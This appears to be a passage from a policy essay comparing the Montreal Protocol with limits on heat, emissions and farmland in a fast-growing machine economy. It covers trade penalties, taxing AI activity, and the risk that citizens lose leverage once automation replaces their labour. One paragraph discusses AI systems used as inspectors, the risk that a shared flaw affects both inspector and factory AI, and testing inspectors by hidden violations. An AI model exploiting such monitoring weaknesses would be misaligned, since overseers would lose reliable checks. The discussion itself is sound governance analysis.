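| What helped to protect the ozone layer | Would it help with a machine economy? |
|---|---|
| A few chemical companies made most of the harmful products | Few companies make advanced AI chips, but many run mines and power stations |
| Companies could develop substitutes | Clean energy can replace coal, but indoor farms can't yet replace fields |
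| Countries outside the treaty risked losing trade | Yes, while machine industries still need foreign chips, ore or customers |
| Rich countries helped poorer ones pay | Yes, and growth would make this easier |
| Scientists could detect violations in the air | Yes for carbon dioxide, less easily for heat |
| Everyone needed protection from ultraviolet light | People need a habitable Earth, but machines may not |

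Even a successful treaty needs continued funding for monitoring instruments. Monitoring caught a large violation in 2018, when scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, were rising again. Air samples pointed to eastern China, and emissions fell after the discovery. But Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that scientists are losing the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery.

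The biggest difference from the ozone case may be speed. Chemists warned about the ozone layer in 1974, and governments signed a treaty to protect it 13 years later. An economy that doubled every year would grow more than 8,000-fold in that time. Countries rarely agree on limits before the damage is obvious, but with growth that fast they would need to.

### Would the rules last?

Competition between countries could undo a heat cap that worked within one country. Suppose two economies start at the same size. One accepts a cap and doubles every two years, while the other refuses and doubles every year. After ten years, the second is 32 times as large as the first. By then it may have little need to trade with the first and may have a much stronger army.

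Trade penalties work best before such a gap opens. The European Union makes importers pay for the carbon emitted in making steel, cement and some other goods imported since January 2026. Countries could charge for heat or lost farmland in the same way. They could also refuse to sell AI chips to countries that ignored the limits, but this would work only while those countries couldn't make their own.

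Inspectors will probably need AI to understand automated factories. If the same company supplied the factory's AI and the inspector's, one flaw could affect both. Governments could use systems from competing companies and test them by hiding violations for them to find. Physical limits would also help, because people can check a river's flow or the area of a wheat field with simple instruments. A tax based on future damage depends on models that few people can check. Pueyo warns that governments might automate so many decisions that people kept power only in name.

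Even honest inspectors need a government that will act on what they find. Governments now depend on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. The American government gets more than four-fifths of its revenue from income and payroll taxes, mostly on wages. Korinek argues that governments will have to tax capital or AI-generated activity instead. That would replace the money, but a government that no longer needed its citizens' work would have less reason to listen to them. If robots also did the work of police and soldiers, people could no longer count on human officers to refuse an order.

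Oil states give some idea of what might happen. Several Gulf monarchies use oil income to pay for generous public services but give their citizens little say in government. Norway has also grown rich on oil, but it was an established democracy before it found any and has remained one. These are only a few countries, and even oil states need some human soldiers and officials. But the contrast suggests that people should secure their rights while governments still need them.

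Some measures are therefore urgent. People would need firm legal and practical control over armed robots and the machines' power supply while they could still take it by force. Governments would need to tax AI companies before wages shrank. They would also need to give people shares, heat permits and protected farmland before machine companies had the money and influence to prevent it, and agree a treaty on heat, emissions and land while trade penalties were still effective. Insurance rules should be in place before owners can create millions of polluting agents. Pueyo thinks the point of no return could come well before AI surpasses people at everything, because societies will already depend on automated companies by then.

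Tax rates and the exact size of each cap matter less at the start because countries can tighten them later, as they did under the Montreal Protocol, if people still have the power to do so.
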